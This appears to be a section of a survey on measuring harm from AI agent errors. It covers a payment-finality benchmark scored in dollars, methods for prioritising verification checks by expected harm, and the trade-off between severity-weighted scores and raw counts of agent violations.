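*FinalityBench* measures harm in dollars. A simulated merchant has sent a request to collect a customer's card payment, but the result is not yet final, and the merchant's records may conflict. The agent can wait, retry the collection, ship the goods, issue a refund, write off the debt, close the case or ask an analyst. It must ship within eight minutes or the customer cancels.

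After each run, the benchmark calculates the merchant's position:

cash received − cost of goods shipped − money owed to the customer − dispute fee − cost of asking an analyst

It subtracts this from the position of a reference procedure that is given in advance when and how the payment will resolve. The difference is the loss that better information could have avoided. The reference is not perfect, since a search of 40 tasks found a better plan in two of them, both involving a later payment dispute, which the procedure had no advance information about.

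The benchmark ran eight hand-written procedures and the reference on 321 tasks, five times each. The results show that a duplicate count can be a poor measure of harm. Seven of the eight procedures caused no duplicates, yet their average losses ranged from $31 to $299 per task. The eighth acted at random and caused duplicates in 15.6% of runs, but its average loss was $259, less than that of the worst of the other seven. The procedure that lost $299 read the payment processor's records once and acted on them. In tasks built to compare successful payments with failed ones, all its losses came from the successful payments, so its main problem was apparently missed sales.

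Accuracy was also misleading. One procedure shipped the goods as soon as the ledger showed that the merchant had requested payment. It made exactly the right decision in 65.7% of runs, more than any other procedure except one that waited for a final answer. But the test included 45 pairs of orders that looked identical at the time of the decision, where one payment in each pair would succeed and the other would fail. The shipping procedure lost an average of $254 on these orders, more than any other procedure, because it could not tell which customers would pay.

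The procedure that waited for a final answer did best overall, with 85.4% accuracy and an average loss of $31. Of its losses, 95% were $138 or less, but the largest was $1,443.

A small test of language models again showed that accuracy did not determine the size of the loss. On 86 runs, Gemini 3.6 Flash made the right decision as often as the procedure that waited (93.0%), but lost about $14 per run, compared with $6 for the procedure. Gemini 3.1 Pro was less accurate, at 87.2%, but lost almost the same amount as Gemini 3.6 Flash.

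The dollar figures depend on assumed costs, including a $25 dispute fee, $18 to ask an analyst, and goods that cost 60% of the sale price. When the benchmark varied these costs in 45 ways, the full ranking stayed the same in only 20. The procedure that waited beat every ordinary rival in all 45, so its lead is much better established than the order of the procedures in the middle.

The calculation also covers only the merchant's finances. It deducts money owed to a customer, but not the customer's overdraft fee or the time spent disputing the charge.

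### Spending checks where mistakes cost most

Estimates of harm can also guide an agent while it works. Dai and Huang describe *Verify What Matters* (Tang and Zhan, 2026) as a method that prioritizes checking actions with high estimated downstream harm. Li notes that the method works within a limited budget for checks and runs them before an action, whereas LIMBO studies checks after a failure. An agent using this method might verify a price before charging a customer but write an internal log entry without a check.

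CASEL applies a similar idea, multiplying the estimated chance that an action is wrong by its consequence. Zhang and colleagues compared ways of choosing which actions to check in simulated tasks of 20 actions each. The three rules below had the same computing budget:

| Actions checked first | Tasks with no failed action | Tasks with a serious mistake | Average harm per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely to fail | 48.8% | 14.8% | 0.184 |
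| Worst consequence if wrong | 43.5% | 4.4% | 0.136 |
| Highest product of the two | 46.3% | 5.8% | 0.120 |

Each rule performs best on a different measure. A company that chose by the number of successful tasks would pick the rule that produced about three times as many serious mistakes as either alternative.

The two rules that accounted for consequences also required human approval for 13% to 14% of actions, compared with 7% for the other rule, so part of their advantage came from human effort. CASEL's own method, which also weighs the cost of each type of check, required approval for 8.7% of actions and had an average harm of 0.123. These results depend on the simulation's assumptions about how well each check works, including the assumption that human approval removes 96% of failures.

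Anand and Singh give a rule for whether a single check is worth its price. A check pays for itself if it costs no more than

λ × (1 − *g*) × ρ × μ

where λ is the cost of an error and μ is the chance that the work the agent received is already wrong. If an error costs $1,200, the inherited work is wrong 5% of the time, the check catches half of such errors, and the chance of a new error is 2%, the check is worth up to $29. The rule ignores later steps, so a check that also stops an error from spreading would be worth more.

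### Simple counts or severity weights?

Many harms have no obvious price, and a tester may prefer a scale of severity. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, give violations a weight of 0.25, 0.5 or 1 for low, medium or high severity. Their safety score is

1 − chance of a violation × average severity of a violation

They applied it to customer-service tasks in a study of 15 models. Newer models broke the rules less often, but incorrect charges and refunds remained the most common violation.

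Because the score is an average, it can be the same for frequent minor violations and rare severe ones. An agent with low-severity violations in 8% of runs scores 0.98, and so does an agent with high-severity violations in 2% of runs. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score because good results elsewhere could hide rare, severe failures.

Their method also scores each run only by its most severe violation. This avoids counting one cause many times, but a run with one wrong refund gets the same score as a run with sixteen equally serious ones, so the score can't measure how far a fault has spread. A language model identifies the violations, which the researchers acknowledge as a limitation. Their separate measure of fault tolerance divides accuracy with injected faults by accuracy without them, so it doesn't account for severity.

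Counting duplicates is more objective than scoring their severity. Two testers who apply the same rules to the same effect ledger will get the same number, and they can compare it across models without agreeing on how harmful an unwanted email is. Counts still require some judgement, such as whether to include a refunded charge or a repeated ticket update that changed nothing. But readers can check the rules for such cases more easily than a severity score of 0.5.

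Severity weights are more useful for deciding whether to deploy an agent, but the right weights depend on the company. A repeated message may only annoy a shop's customers, but it may be a serious problem if it tells a hospital to give a second dose. A benchmark with one fixed set of weights would be wrong for many of its users.

Testers can avoid choosing between the two by publishing separate counts for each type of action, including missing actions, so that companies can weight the counts by their own costs. If one agent does no worse than another on any type and better on at least one, it scores better under any positive weights. If it repeats fewer payments but more emails, the tester can report how much worse a repeated payment would have to be than a repeated email for that agent to score better.
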